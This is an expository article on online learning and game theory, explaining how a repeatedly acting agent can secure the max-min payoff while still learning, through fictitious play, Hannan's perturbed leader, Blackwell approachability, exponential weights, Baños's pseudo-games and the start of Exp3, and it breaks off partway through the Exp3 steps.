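# Safe payoff guarantees for learning agents: securing the max-min value in an unknown environment

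## The max-min value and what a learner can be asked to guarantee

A safe payoff guarantee is a promise about the long-run average payoff of a decision-maker who acts repeatedly without knowing how the environment works. The decision-maker, called an agent in the literature, may be an investor, a central bank or a computer program. The promise has two parts, safety and consistency. Safety requires the agent's average payoff to stay close to the max-min value, the most that the agent could secure even if everything outside its control went as badly as possible. Consistency requires the agent also to learn, so that its average rises to what the actual environment allows. Game theorists took up the problem in the 1950s. Economists came to it later by studying agents whose models of the world are wrong, and computer scientists by studying programs that must try actions to learn their payoffs.

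Either demand is easy to meet alone, and most of the theory concerns meeting both. Whether an agent can do so depends on details that are easy to overlook: whether it may randomise, what it sees after each round, and which environments the guarantee covers.

### The repeated decision

In each round, the agent picks an action a from a finite set A before seeing the outcome y, which comes from a set Y. The pair yields a payoff u(a, y). A history is the list of all past actions and outcomes. A rule (also called a "policy" or "strategy") maps each history to the next action or, if the agent may randomise, to a probability for each action.

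The phrase "whatever the environment" covers far more in some theorems than in others, depending on how outcomes can be generated. Fudenberg and Levine (1995), in *Conditional Universal Consistency*, let the probabilities of the next outcome depend on the history in any way, which covers a coin, a market, and an opponent who has studied every past move. They exclude only outcomes that respond to the agent's current random draw. Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, works with a much narrower class, in which each action has its own fixed probability distribution over outcomes.

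### Two max-min values

The pure max-min value is the best that an agent can secure with a single action:

v(pure) = max over a of min over y of u(a, y).

For each action one finds the worst payoff, and then one takes the action whose worst payoff is highest. The mixed max-min value allows the agent to choose a probability distribution α over actions instead:

v(mixed) = max over α of min over y of Σ α(a) u(a, y), where the sum runs over the actions.

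The mixed value is never below the pure one, because playing one action with probability one is itself a distribution. It can be much higher, as in matching pennies. The agent names Heads or Tails, a coin shows Heads or Tails, and the agent receives 1 for a match and −1 for a mismatch. Both actions have a worst case of −1, so the pure value is −1. If the agent names Heads with probability q, its expected payoff is 2q − 1 when the coin shows Heads and 1 − 2q when it shows Tails. The smaller of these is −|2q − 1|, which has its maximum of 0 at q = 1/2, so the mixed value is 0.

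The higher value, 0, is a lower bound on the expected payoff. An agent that randomises half and half still loses about every other round, and its average payoff settles near 0 only over many rounds. The bound also requires the draw to stay secret, because an opponent who could see it before placing the coin would hold the agent to −1.

In the game theory that began in the 1950s, the target is the mixed value. Monderer and Tennenholtz, in *Dynamic Non-Bayesian Decision Making*, describe the results of Blackwell, Hannan, Baños and Megiddo (1956 to 1980) this way, but define their own "safety level" with the pure formula. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, also uses the mixed value, but he writes in costs, so his "minimax value" is a ceiling on cost rather than a floor on payoff. Research on Markov games, in which the players' actions change the state, and research on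 exploiting weak opponents also allow randomisation. Lanzani's work on wrong models uses the pure value. Work on safe exploration often uses neither value, and its floor is instead the payoff of a baseline, an action or policy that the agent already knows.

The choice of standard matters a good deal. In matching pennies, a rule that lost every round would still meet the pure standard, which is −1, the lowest possible payoff.

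### Heads, Tails or Out

Lanzani adds a third action to matching pennies, staying out, which has a payoff of zero whatever the coin shows. This example illustrates most of the theory.

| Action | Coin shows Heads | Coin shows Tails | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bet Heads | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Bet Tails | −1 | 1 | −1 |
| Stay Out | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The pure max-min value is now 0, which the agent secures by choosing Out. Randomising can't improve on this, because an agent who bets Heads with probability q and Tails with probability r has a worst expected payoff of −|q − r|, which is never above 0. The pure and mixed values are equal because Out guarantees 0, as the secret coin toss did in matching pennies. They would differ again if Out had a negative payoff. With a payoff of −0.2 for Out, the pure value would be −0.2, while an even mixture of the two bets would still secure an expected payoff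 of 0.

### Safety as a formula

Let v be the max-min value and ε a small positive number. A rule is ε-safe if, in every environment of the class under study,

lim inf as t → ∞ of [u(a₁, y₁) + … + u(aₜ, yₜ)] / t ≥ v − ε, with probability one.

This is Lanzani's condition, with v the pure value. It uses the limit inferior, the lowest level to which the running average keeps returning, because the average may never settle. Suppose an agent always bets Heads, and the coin shows Heads once, then Tails twice, then Heads four times, and so on, with each block twice as long as the last. The running average keeps swinging between about 1/3 and −1/3. Its limit inferior is −1/3, so the rule is not ε-safe for any ε below 1/3, even though the agent is well ahead at the end of every Heads block.

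Always staying out passes the test because the average payoff is exactly 0 in every environment. But this also shows that safety is a weak requirement. If the coin lands Heads with probability 0.6, betting Heads earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 per round on average, and an agent who always stays out forgoes this gain however long it plays. The rule loses nothing only when the coin has no bias worth exploiting.

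### Consistency and regret

What the cautious agent has forgone is its regret, the payoff of some stated benchmark minus the payoff obtained, summed over rounds. The usual benchmark is the best fixed action in hindsight, i.e., the single action that would have earned most against the outcomes that actually occurred:

R(T) = max over a of Σ u(a, yₜ) − Σ u(aₜ, yₜ), with both sums running over rounds 1 to T.

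If 60 of the first 100 tosses come up Heads, betting Heads throughout would have earned 20. An agent who stayed out has a regret of 20, and one who always bet Tails has a regret of 40.

A rule is universally consistent if its average regret R(T)/T against this benchmark becomes negligible whatever the environment does. Fudenberg and Levine (2009), in *Learning and Equilibrium*, describe the standard as doing about as well as if one had known the frequencies of the outcomes in advance. Meeting this standard in every environment is demanding, but the standard itself is modest because the agent need not exploit patterns in the order of outcomes. Against a coin that alternates between Heads and Tails, the best fixed action earns nothing, so a universally consistent agent may earn nothing too, even though anyone who noticed the pattern could win every round.

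The weaker version applies only when one of the agent's models is true or nearly true. Lanzani calls a rule ε-consistent under correct specification if, in that case, its long-run average payoff comes within ε of the expected payoff of the truly best action. He has in mind an agent willing to give up some payoff to use a simple model, but not when that model is right.

Universal consistency implies safety, by a theorem from the 1950s. The weaker version does not, and Lanzani's coin example shows why. An agent considers two models of a coin, one in which it lands Heads with probability 0.9 and one in which it does so with probability 0.4. The agent starts by giving them equal probability, updates by Bayes' rule, and always takes the action with the highest expected payoff. If 0.9 is right, it soon bets Heads and averages 0.8. If 0.4 is right, it soon bets Tails and averages 0.2. No action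 does better in either case, so the rule is consistent when a model is right. But suppose the true probability is 0.6. Both models are then wrong, which the literature calls misspecification, but 0.4 fits the tosses better. As data accumulate, the agent becomes more confident in 0.4 and settles on Tails. It wins four bets in ten and averages −0.2 forever, even though it could always get 0 by choosing Out.

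An estimate can also fail without any fixed prior belief, because the environment reacts to the agent. Suppose the agent bets on whichever side has come up more often. This works well against a coin with a constant bias, but an opponent who keeps the same tally can show the other side each time, so that the agent loses every round and averages −1. Fudenberg and Levine point out that anyone who can predict the next action of any deterministic rule can choose the outcome that hurts it most, so a universally consistent rule must sometimes randomise.

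### Three kinds of ignorance

So far the agent has known the payoff table and lacked only knowledge of how outcomes arise. Monderer and Tennenholtz call this strategic uncertainty. Their example is an investor who trades a stock index. She can work out her profit for any given movement of the index, but she does not know how it will move. Such an agent can compute the max-min action before the first round, so it can play safely from the start. The open question is what it can gain beyond the max-min value.

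An agent has payoff uncertainty when it does not know u itself. Monderer and Tennenholtz imagine a second investor, who buys units in a fund that does not disclose its strategy. Even if he knew that every stock would rise by one per cent, he could not say what his units would earn. In the coin game, an agent with payoff uncertainty faces three unlabelled buttons. One is Out, but the agent has to press buttons to find it, and a button that has paid 1 so far may pay −1 next time.

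What the agent sees after each round matters as much as what it knew beforehand. Under full feedback, it learns the payoff every action would have given. Under bandit feedback, named after slot machines ("one-armed bandits"), it sees only the payoff of the action it took. With full feedback, an agent can stay out for 1,000 tosses without losing anything. The observed frequency of Heads will then usually be within about three percentage points of the truth, and the agent can use it to decide whether to bet. With bandit feedback, staying out still guarantees a payoff of 0 but gives no information about the coin, so the agent can learn about it only by betting.

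The remaining kind of ignorance concerns how present actions change later states. The benchmark of the best fixed action omits these effects because it takes the sequence of outcomes as given. Fudenberg and Levine illustrate this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where defecting gives a higher payoff than cooperating in any single round. Always defecting is universally consistent, yet always cooperating would give a much higher payoff against an opponent who plays Tit-for-Tat, copying the agent's previous move.

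To include these effects one has to build the states into the max-min value. Jafarnia-Jahromi, Jain and Nayyar (2021), in *Learning Zero-sum Stochastic Games with Posterior Sampling*, do so for an agent who knows the payoffs but not the transition probabilities, the chances of moving from one state to another. Their value is the highest long-run average expected payoff that a rule can secure against every rule of the opponent, both of which may randomise and use the whole history:

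J = sup over the agent's rules of inf over the opponent's rules of lim inf as T → ∞ of (1/T) E[r₁ + … + r_T],

where rₜ is the payoff in round t. They measure regret against J, i.e., as T·J minus the expected total payoff. This is a different benchmark from the best fixed action, and the two can disagree sharply. If the coin in the betting game always shows Heads, an agent who stays out has no regret against the max-min value and a regret of 1 per round against the best fixed action.

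Games with states pose a further difficulty, because an opponent might lock the agent into a bad state before it has learned enough to stay away. The agent's regret would then grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Jafarnia-Jahromi and colleagues rule this out by assuming that, whatever fixed policy the opponent follows, the agent can get from any state to any other in a bounded expected time. The problem can be seen in a version of the coin game where the coin is fair but one of the three buttons breaks the machine, so that every later round pays −1. An agent who knew which button to avoid would average 0. For a learner who doesn't know, there is at least one of the three possible machines on which its first press hits the bad button with probability at least 1/3. On that machine its expected average is −1/3 or worse, however long it plays and whatever learning method it uses.

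### What a long-run average leaves out

Because ε-safety is defined by a limit, no finite stretch of play affects whether a rule is ε-safe. An agent who loses its first million bets and stays out from then on has an average payoff of −1,000,000/t after t rounds. That average is still −0.01 after a hundred million rounds, but it tends to 0, so the rule is ε-safe for every ε. A rule can also be ε-safe if its losses never stop. If the agent loses a bet in rounds 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on and stays out otherwise, its total loss after t rounds is about √t, which grows without bound, but its average loss is about 1/√t, which tends to 0. The guarantee therefore doesn't protect an agent who would go bankrupt at −100.

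Fudenberg and Levine observe that results in the first few periods depend on how well the player happens to guess, so no standard like universal consistency can hold there. A bound on regret is more useful than a guarantee that holds only in the limit, because it caps the average shortfall at each horizon. If regret never exceeds 2√T, for instance, the average shortfall is at most 0.2 after 100 rounds and 0.02 after 10,000.

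Monderer and Tennenholtz count the rounds in which the payoff falls below the safety level, rather than averaging payoffs. Their standard is stricter in one respect, because a later win cannot make up for an earlier loss. An agent who wins and loses alternate bets averages 0 and so satisfies ε-safety, but falls below the safety level in half of all rounds. However, the count does not reflect how large each loss is.

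The early rounds may be nearly all that matters to an impatient agent. If each round counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, the first 20 rounds account for 88 per cent of the total weight.

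## 1956–1999: rules that are safe and consistent whatever the environment does

An agent that knows its payoff table and sees every outcome can be both safe and consistent, even when the environment reacts to its past moves. David Blackwell and James Hannan proved this by different methods in the mid-1950s, each showing that such an agent can be universally consistent. In *Consistency and Cautious Fictitious Play*, Fudenberg and Levine (1995) treated safety and universal consistency as two requirements on a learning rule and gave a simple rule that meets both.

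### Why a consistent rule is safe

Let γ be the frequencies of the outcomes over T rounds, and let V(γ) be the average payoff of the best fixed action against them. Let α* be the mixture of actions that secures the mixed max-min value. Then

V(γ) ≥ u(α*, γ) ≥ min over y of u(α*, y) = v(mixed).

The first inequality holds because the payoff of a mixture is an average of the payoffs of single actions, so the best single action does at least as well. The second holds because the payoff against a mix of outcomes is an average of the payoffs against each outcome, so it can't be lower than the worst of those payoffs. The agent's average payoff equals V(γ) − R(T)/T, so a rule with average regret of at most ε gives an average payoff of at least v(mixed) − ε.

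Von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that this floor cannot be raised, since for some frequencies the best reply earns only v(mixed). In matching pennies, the best fixed bet averages |2p − 1| when a share p of the tosses are Heads, which is 0 at p = 1/2. A consistent agent therefore secures about 0, the mixed value.

### How an environment beats fictitious play

The obvious way to keep regret low is to choose the best reply to the frequencies observed so far. George Brown proposed this rule around 1950 under the name fictitious play. In machine learning, as *Exponential Lower Bounds for Fictitious Play in Potential Games* (2023) points out, the same rule goes by "Follow the Leader". In the coin game it means betting on whichever side has come up more often, and a coin that simply alternates is enough to beat it. Suppose that the agent bets Heads when the tally is level and that the coin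 starts with Tails:

| Toss | Heads minus Tails so far | Bet | Coin shows | Payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Heads | Tails | −1 |
| 2 | −1 | Tails | Heads | −1 |
| 3 | 0 | Heads | Tails | −1 |
| 4 | −1 | Tails | Heads | −1 |

The agent loses every round, although it would have lost nothing by staying out. After any even number of tosses T, the agent has earned −T, while the best fixed action would have earned 0.

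A different deterministic rule would be just as predictable. Suppose the coin shows Tails whenever the agent is about to bet Heads, and Heads whenever it is about to bet Tails or stay out. The agent never wins. If it bets Heads in h of the T rounds, it earns at most −h, while the best fixed action earns |T − 2h|. Its regret is at least h + |T − 2h|, which is always at least T/2. Always staying out is deterministic and safe, but its regret in this environment is T. Randomising helps because the environment has to fix the coin before the agent randomly picks its action.

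Fictitious play can fail even when the players' interests coincide. Monderer, Samet and Sela (1997), in *Belief Affirming in Learning Processes*, consider two players who each receive 1 if they choose the same action and 0 otherwise. If they start on different actions and both use fictitious play, they may keep switching at the same time and never coordinate. Each player then earns 0 in every round, despite expecting about 0.5 from the next one. Either could have secured an expected 0.5 per round by tossing a fair coin to choose an action.

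### When the leader rarely changes

In both failures the agent keeps switching. Monderer and colleagues prove that fictitious play can fail only in this way, a result that Fudenberg and Levine reached independently. The leader after round t is the best reply to the first t outcomes. The argument considers an agent with one round of foresight, who plays the leader after round t in each round t. This agent does at least as well as the best fixed action. If this holds up to round T − 1, the agent has earned at least as much over those rounds as any fixed action, including the leader after round T. The agent plays that leader in round T, so its total is still at least as high as the leader's.

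Fictitious play differs from this imaginary agent only by being one round late, which matters only in rounds where the leader changes. Hence

regret ≤ (largest possible payoff difference) × (number of changes of leader).

With payoffs between −1 and 1 and 50 changes in 10,000 rounds, regret is at most 100, or 0.01 per round. If the share of rounds with a change tends to zero, fictitious play is consistent and therefore safe. But whether this condition holds depends on the environment, which can force a change in every round by keeping the agent close to indifferent.

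Fictitious play also secures the value of a zero-sum game if the opponent uses it too. Julia Robinson proved in 1951 that the players' expectations then converge to the value. Monderer and colleagues show that a fictitious player always expects at least as much from the next round as it has averaged so far. Because the two players' average payoffs sum to zero, those averages must converge to the value as well. But this result covers only one type of opponent, and convergence can be slow. *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) describes games that Daskalakis and Pan found in which the number of rounds needed grows exponentially with the number of strategies if ties break unfavourably.

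### Hannan's random tally

Hannan's 1957 theorem removes the dependence on the environment by adding noise to the tally. Gilliland and Ramamoorthi (2010), in *A Conversation with James Hannan*, describe his strategy as playing a smoothed best reply to the opponent's past moves at each stage. In a version for matching pennies, the agent draws a fresh random number Z before each toss, uniform between −M and M, and adds it to the count of Heads minus Tails. It bets Heads if the sum is positive and Tails if it is negative.

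The noise sometimes makes the agent follow the wrong leader. By the foresight argument, with Z treated as a batch of imaginary tosses before the first round, this adds at most M/2 to the agent's expected regret over the whole game. But the environment can no longer force changes of leader. One toss moves the tally by 1, and the chance that Z lies just where this alters the bet is at most 1/(2M). Each altered bet adds 2 to the regret, so betting before seeing the toss adds at most T/M in expectation over T rounds. The total, M/2 + T/M, is lowest at M = √(2T), where it equals √(2T). Over 10,000 tosses, the agent draws Z from between about −141 and 141, and its expected regret is at most about 141, whatever the coin does. Against the alternating coin that defeated fictitious play, it wins about half its bets.

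Hannan proved a bound of this order for general games with finitely many actions. Gilliland notes in *Approximation to Bayes Risk in Sequences of Non-Finite Decision Problems* that it holds uniformly over the opponent's sequences of moves. Computer scientists call the same idea "follow the perturbed leader". *A Counter-Example to Karlin's Strong Conjecture for Fictitious Play* (2014) describes it as a close relative of fictitious play with average error of order 1/√t.

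Few people read Hannan's paper closely at the time. Gilliland and Ramamoorthi partly blame its cryptic style and notation, and list later work that rediscovered his strategy without recognising it. Researchers now often call universal consistency "Hannan consistency".

### Blackwell's geometry

Blackwell (1956), in *An analog of the minimax theorem for vector payoffs*, studied a more general problem in which each round yields a vector (a list of numbers) instead of a single payoff. He called a set of vectors approachable if the agent can force the average vector towards it whatever the environment does. He showed that a closed convex set is approachable exactly when, for every probability distribution over outcomes, the agent has a mixture of actions whose expected vector lies in the set.

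The condition lets the agent know the distribution before choosing, but the minimax theorem gives a strategy that doesn't need this knowledge. If the current average lies outside the set, the agent finds the nearest point of the set and draws the plane through it perpendicular to the line from the average. The whole set lies on the far side of this plane. Getting across the plane is a problem with a single number as its payoff, so the minimax theorem applies. If the agent can reply to each distribution with a vector on the far side, it also has one mixture that puts the expected vector there against every outcome. Playing such a mixture in each round moves the average towards the set, and the distance shrinks at a rate of about 1/√t.

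To obtain universal consistency, Blackwell used the outcome frequencies γ and the average payoff x as his vector, and all pairs (γ, x) with x ≥ V(γ) as his target set. This set is convex because V is the maximum of several linear functions. The condition holds because an agent who knew γ could bring the pair into the set by playing the best reply to γ.

Sergiu Hart and Andreu Mas-Colell later applied approachability to the vector of regrets, which has one entry per action. The target is for no entry to be positive. The resulting rule plays each action with probability proportional to its positive regret. Suppose six of ten tosses have come up Heads and the agent has won three bets and lost seven, for a total of −4. Always betting Heads would have earned 2 and always betting Tails −2, so the regrets are 6 and 2. The agent now bets Heads with probability 3/4. If the coin shows Heads, the agent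 expects to earn 1/2, and the regrets change on average by +1/2 and −3/2. Weighted by the current regrets, these changes sum to 6 × 1/2 − 2 × 3/2 = 0, and the sum is also zero if the coin shows Tails.

Because of this cancellation, the expected change in the regret vector each round is at right angles to the vector itself, so the vector lengthens only as a random walk does. With K actions and payoffs between −1 and 1, its expected squared length grows by at most 4K a round, so expected regret after T rounds is at most 2√(KT). For three actions and 10,000 rounds, that is about 346.

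### The exponential rule

Fudenberg and Levine kept Hannan's idea of a smoothed best reply but gave it an explicit formula. If γ is the frequency of past outcomes, the agent plays action a with probability

α(a) = exp(κ u(a, γ)) / Σ exp(κ u(b, γ)), where the sum runs over all actions b.

The number κ sets how sharply the agent responds to differences in past performance. In Heads, Tails or Out, if 60 per cent of past tosses were Heads, the three actions would have had average payoffs of 0.2, −0.2 and 0, and an agent with κ = 10 plays them with probabilities of about 0.87, 0.02 and 0.12. If only 50.5 per cent were Heads, the probabilities are about 0.37, 0.30 and 0.33. Fictitious play would bet Heads with certainty in both cases. The two rules differ most when the actions have nearly equal average payoffs, which is where an opponent can exploit fictitious play.

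In *Conditional Universal Consistency*, drafted in 1995 and published in 1999, Fudenberg and Levine prove consistency by treating the formula as the solution of an altered problem. The agent maximises its payoff plus a small bonus for randomising:

V_κ(γ) = max over α of [u(α, γ) + H(α)/κ],

where H(α) = −Σ α(a) ln α(a) is the entropy of the mixture. Entropy is 0 for a single action and at most ln K for K actions, so V_κ exceeds the true benchmark V by no more than (ln K)/κ. The advantage of V_κ is that it has no kinks, whereas V has one wherever the best action changes. The alternating coin kept the agent at a kink. Each time the tally moved away from level, the total payoff of the best fixed action rose by 1 while the agent lost 1.

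Without kinks, the benchmark cannot outrun the agent in this way. When outcome y arrives in round t, the smoothed total t·V_κ rises by

u(α, y) + H(α)/κ + (a remainder of order 1/t),

where α is the mixture that the agent has just played. The agent's own expected payoff in that round is u(α, y). The gap between benchmark and agent therefore widens by at most (ln K)/κ plus a remainder whose average vanishes. A law of large numbers carries the result over from expected to actual payoffs. With three actions, κ = 110 brings the long-run average regret down to 0.01.

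For a fixed κ, this argument leaves a permanent allowance of (ln K)/κ. *Consistency of Vanishingly Smooth Fictitious Play* shows that rules whose smoothing fades over time are consistent, answering a question from Drew Fudenberg and Satoru Takahashi.

### The shortfall after a finite number of rounds

The rule gives a bound for every horizon if the agent applies the exponential to total instead of average past payoffs. Each action then has the weight exp(η × its total payoff so far), and the agent plays actions in proportion to their weights. Computer scientists developed this version, known as exponential weights, around the same time.

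Suppose that payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Let W be the sum of the weights, which starts at K, let G be the agent's total expected payoff and let G* be the total payoff of the best fixed action. After T rounds W is at least the weight of the best action, so ln W ≥ ηG*. In each round ln W rises by at most η times the agent's expected payoff plus η²/8, by a standard inequality of Wassily Hoeffding's for bounded random variables. Adding up the rounds gives ln W ≤ ln K + ηG + η²T/8. The two estimates together yield

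G* − G ≤ (ln K)/η + ηT/8.

A small η makes the agent slow to leave bad actions, and a large η makes it overreact to recent outcomes. The best compromise is η = √(8 ln K / T), where the two terms are equal and

expected regret ≤ √(T ln K / 2).

For K = 3 and T = 10,000, the shortfall is at most about 74, or 0.0074 per round. Payoffs between −1 and 1 span twice the range, so these bounds double to 148 and 0.0148. The bound depends on the number of actions only through a logarithm, so having 1,000 actions instead of three makes it only two and a half times as large.

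In Heads, Tails or Out, the agent's expected average payoff over 10,000 tosses is therefore at least −0.0148 whatever the coin does, and at least 0.185 if 60 per cent of the tosses come up Heads. Compared with always staying out, the exponential rule risks an expected total loss of at most 148, but in the 60 per cent case it can expect to earn most of the 2,000 that always betting Heads would earn.

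No rule could do very much better. Against a fair coin, every rule has an expected payoff of 0, but chance makes one side come up more often, and whichever fixed bet turns out better earns about 80 on average over 10,000 tosses. No rule can therefore keep its worst-case expected regret below about 80.

These bounds concern expected payoffs, but the actual payoffs also depend on the agent's random draws. With payoffs between 0 and 1, the probability that the actual total over 10,000 rounds falls more than 152 below its expected value is at most 1 per cent. This margin is about twice the bound on what the agent loses by having to learn. The best η depends on T, which the agent may not know. In that case, it can restart the rule in blocks that double in length, which makes the bound about 3.4 times as large.

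### Patterns and hunches

Fudenberg and Levine let the agent exploit patterns, such as a coin that alternates between Heads and Tails, by sorting rounds into categories and running a separate copy of the smoothed rule in each. The sorting uses only information available before the outcome. The agent then does nearly as well as if it had known the outcome frequencies within every category, a standard they call conditional consistency. If the categories are "last toss Heads" and "last toss Tails", the alternating coin always lands the same way within each category, so the agent soon wins almost every round.

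Adding categories weakens the guarantee. By the same bound, expected regret with m categories and η tuned to each is at most √(mT ln K / 2), or twice that for payoffs between −1 and 1. Over 10,000 tosses, using two categories instead of one raises the bound from 148 to 210. Conditioning on the last ten tosses creates 1,024 categories and raises it to about 4,740, or 0.47 a round, which guarantees very little. Fudenberg and Levine require the number of categories in use to become negligible relative to the number of rounds. If every round had its own category, the agent would have to predict each outcome exactly.

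They also use categories to help an impatient agent. Suppose the agent has a hunch that the coin runs in streaks and wants to bet on whatever came up last. This does very well if the hunch is right but loses every round if the coin alternates. The agent can instead sort rounds by the bet the hunch implies and start each category with a large imaginary sample that supports that bet. It then follows the hunch until the evidence against it outweighs the imaginary sample. Fudenberg and Levine prove that for any rule and any ε there is a conditional rule of this kind whose discounted payoff is at most ε lower, whatever the outcomes and for every way of weighting rounds in which later rounds count for less. The agent can therefore start with almost any strategy and avoid lasting failure while giving up little early payoff, although a bad hunch still lowers its payoff until the data outweigh it.

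### Outcomes that depend on earlier actions

The benchmark behind all these rules still takes the outcomes as given. Fudenberg and Levine consider this benchmark most natural when the agent meets a stream of anonymous opponents from a large population, so that its behaviour today does not affect whom it faces tomorrow or how they act.

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma against Tit-for-Tat, the benchmark ranks rules in the wrong order. Suppose each player gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player gets 0. An agent who always cooperates averages 3 a round but has a regret of 2 a round, because defecting would have earned 5 a round against Tit-for-Tat's record of constant cooperation. An agent who always defects averages about 1 a round and has no regret.

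Safety does not have this defect. The max-min value here is 1, and a universally consistent agent secures an average payoff of nearly 1 or more even if the opponent's moves depend on everything the agent has done. However, the proof requires that the payoff table be the same in every round and that the agent be able to work out what each action it did not take would have earned.

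## 1968–2025: keeping the guarantee when the payoffs are unknown

Alfredo Baños proved in 1968 that an agent can secure the mixed max-min value even if it has never seen the payoff table and learns only its own payoff after each round. The rules of Hannan, Blackwell, and Fudenberg and Levine all use the payoffs that untried actions would have earned, so an agent facing three unlabelled buttons cannot apply them.

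### Baños's pseudo-games

Baños called his problem a pseudo-game. The player knows it has m actions and sees its own loss after each round. It does not know what the opponent can do or has done. The opponent knows everything, including the mixtures the player used in earlier rounds. Losses may also depend on chance, as long as their average square stays below some bound.

Such a game still has a value, although the player cannot compute it. Baños proved that the player has rules that secure this value in the long run. If xₜ is its payoff in round t, then whatever the opponent does,

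lim inf as T → ∞ of (x₁ + … + x_T)/T ≥ v(mixed), with probability one.

This is ε-safety for every ε at once, measured against the max-min value in mixed strategies. A player who doesn't know the payoff table eventually does at least as well as it could have guaranteed by knowing it.

Baños's rules divide play into intervals of growing length. The nth interval lasts n^α rounds, rounded down, so for α = 2 the intervals last 1, 4 and 9 rounds, and so on. The player draws each action in an interval from the same mixture, then picks the next mixture based on its past play and losses.

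A player can judge a mixture by keeping it constant for many rounds and averaging the payoffs. A single payoff is little evidence, but over 400 rounds with payoffs between −1 and 1, the average usually lies within 0.1 of the expected payoff. If the mixture secures the value, its average can fall below the value only through chance errors of this size, so a clear shortfall indicates that the mixture does not secure it.

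Longer intervals give more accurate averages but leave time for fewer mixtures. Baños showed that α = (m + 2)/m is a good compromise. With two actions, α is 2 and the first 10,000 rounds contain about 31 intervals; with ten actions, α is 1.2 and they contain about 94. The intervals should presumably be shorter when there are more actions because there are more mixtures to compare.

Nimrod Megiddo (1979) also proved that a player who sees only its own payoffs can secure the value. His discussion paper, *On Repeated Games with Incomplete Information Played by Non-Bayesian Players*, appeared in a journal the following year. A non-Bayesian player has no prior probabilities over the games it might be playing.

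### The max-min value in almost every round

The guarantee is much easier to meet when the target is the pure max-min value. Monderer and Tennenholtz require at least this value in almost every round, and a deterministic policy can achieve this. The agent tries each action once, then always plays the action whose lowest payoff so far is highest.

Suppose the three buttons X, Y and Z are in fact Bet Heads, Bet Tails and Stay Out, and that the environment is kind for three rounds and then turns hostile:

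| Round | Button | Payoff | Lowest from X | Lowest from Y | Lowest from Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | X | 1 | 1 | – | – |
| 2 | Y | 1 | 1 | 1 | – |
| 3 | Z | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | X | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |
| 5 | Y | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| 6 onwards | Z | 0 | −1 | −1 | 0 |

The agent's payoff falls below the max-min value of 0 twice and never again. In general, some action never yields less than the max-min value v. If another action yields less than v, its lowest payoff stays below that of the max-min action, and the agent never chooses it again. Each of the other actions can therefore yield less than v at most once, so with K actions the payoff falls below v in at most K − 1 rounds. With three actions, this is fewer than 1 per cent of the first 300 rounds, whatever the environment does.

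The policy needs only the agent's own payoffs and never adds or averages them. Monderer and Tennenholtz point out that it works even if the agent can only rank outcomes from worst to best.

The policy is safe but learns very little. After round 5 the agent in the table stays out forever, even if the coin lands Heads 60 per cent of the time from then on. The argument also fails for the mixed value. A player has to randomise to guarantee the mixed value of 0 in matching pennies, so a single loss is not evidence against its mixture. Random payoffs cause a similar problem, because one unlucky draw can rule out an action that is good on average.

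### What seeing the outcome adds

Monderer and Tennenholtz also study a more ambitious standard for games with positive payoffs, the competitive ratio. An action's ratio under a given outcome is the best payoff available under that outcome divided by the action's own payoff. The agent aims for an action whose worst ratio is as low as possible. If that ratio is 5, the agent always gets at least a fifth of what it could have got by knowing the outcome in advance.

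When the payoffs are unknown, what the agent can achieve depends on what it sees. Under perfect monitoring, it sees the outcome as well as its own payoff. This is less than full feedback, because the agent learns an action's payoff under an outcome only by trying that action when that outcome occurs. Under imperfect monitoring, it sees only its payoff, as with bandit feedback.

| Standard to meet in almost every round | Agent sees outcome and payoff | Agent sees only its payoff |
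|---|---|---|
| Pure max-min value | A deterministic policy works | A deterministic policy works |
| Competitive ratio | Only a random policy works | No policy works |

The competitive ratio under perfect monitoring is the upper limit of what can be achieved, and their policy for it fills in the payoff table as the game goes on. In most rounds the agent picks at random among the actions whose worst known ratio is lowest, treating every entry it has not seen as perfect. In a small share of rounds, δ/8, it picks at random among all actions. If some action looks better than it is, these random trials eventually reveal the missing entry. With probability at least 1 − δ, the agent meets the standard in a share 1 − δ of rounds at every horizon beyond some K.

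This K grows only polynomially in the size of the table and in 1/δ, but it can be large. For two actions, two outcomes and δ = 0.1, the formula in the proof gives about 160,000 rounds. The deterministic max-min policy reaches the same share of good rounds after 20 rounds.

The agent needs randomness here because a hostile environment can hide entries from a predictable player. Monderer and Tennenholtz use two games:

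| Action | Game 1, outcome 1 | Game 1, outcome 2 | Game 2, outcome 1 | Game 2, outcome 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 1 | 30 |
| 2 | 30 | 2 | 10 | 2 |

Suppose the environment predicts the agent's action and always picks the outcome with the same number. The agent then sees a payoff of 1 for action 1 and 2 for action 2, and never sees the 10 or the 30. The best worst-case ratio is 5 in game 1, which the agent meets only by playing action 2, and 10 in game 2, which it meets only by playing action 1. A deterministic agent plays the same sequence in both games, so it must fail in at least half the rounds of one of them.

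If the agent can't see the outcomes, randomising does not help either. These numbers fit their second example:

| Action | Game A, outcomes 1, 2, 3 | Game B, outcomes 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42, 10, 2 | 42, 10, 2 |
| 2 | 21, 5, 1 | 5, 1, 21 |

If all three outcomes are equally likely, action 2 yields 1, 5 or 21 with equal probability in both games. An agent that sees only payoffs can't tell the games apart, however long it plays. But action 1 has the better worst-case ratio in game A (1 against 2), and action 2 has the better ratio in game B (10 against 10.5).

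The ratio compares the payoffs of two actions under the same outcome, but the agent never observes both payoffs together. It can still learn each action's average payoff by trying that action often enough. In both games, action 1 averages 18 and action 2 averages 9. Regret against the best fixed action depends only on total payoffs, which is why an agent can keep it low with bandit feedback.

### Exp3: estimating the payoffs not seen

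The standard method is Exp3, short for "exponential-weight algorithm for exploration and exploitation". *The Nonstochastic Multiarmed Bandit Problem* (Auer, Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues, 2002) adapted exponential weights to an agent that sees only the payoff of the action it took. An early version appeared in 1995.

For payoffs between 0 and 1, the agent chooses an exploration rate γ, gives each of its K actions a weight of 1 and repeats four steps:

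1. It sets the probability of each action i to pᵢ = (1 − γ)wᵢ/(w₁ + … + w_K) + γ/K, where wᵢ is the action's weight.
2. It draws an action from these probabilities and receives a payoff x.
3. It records an estimated payoff of x/pᵢ for the action it took and 0 for every other action.
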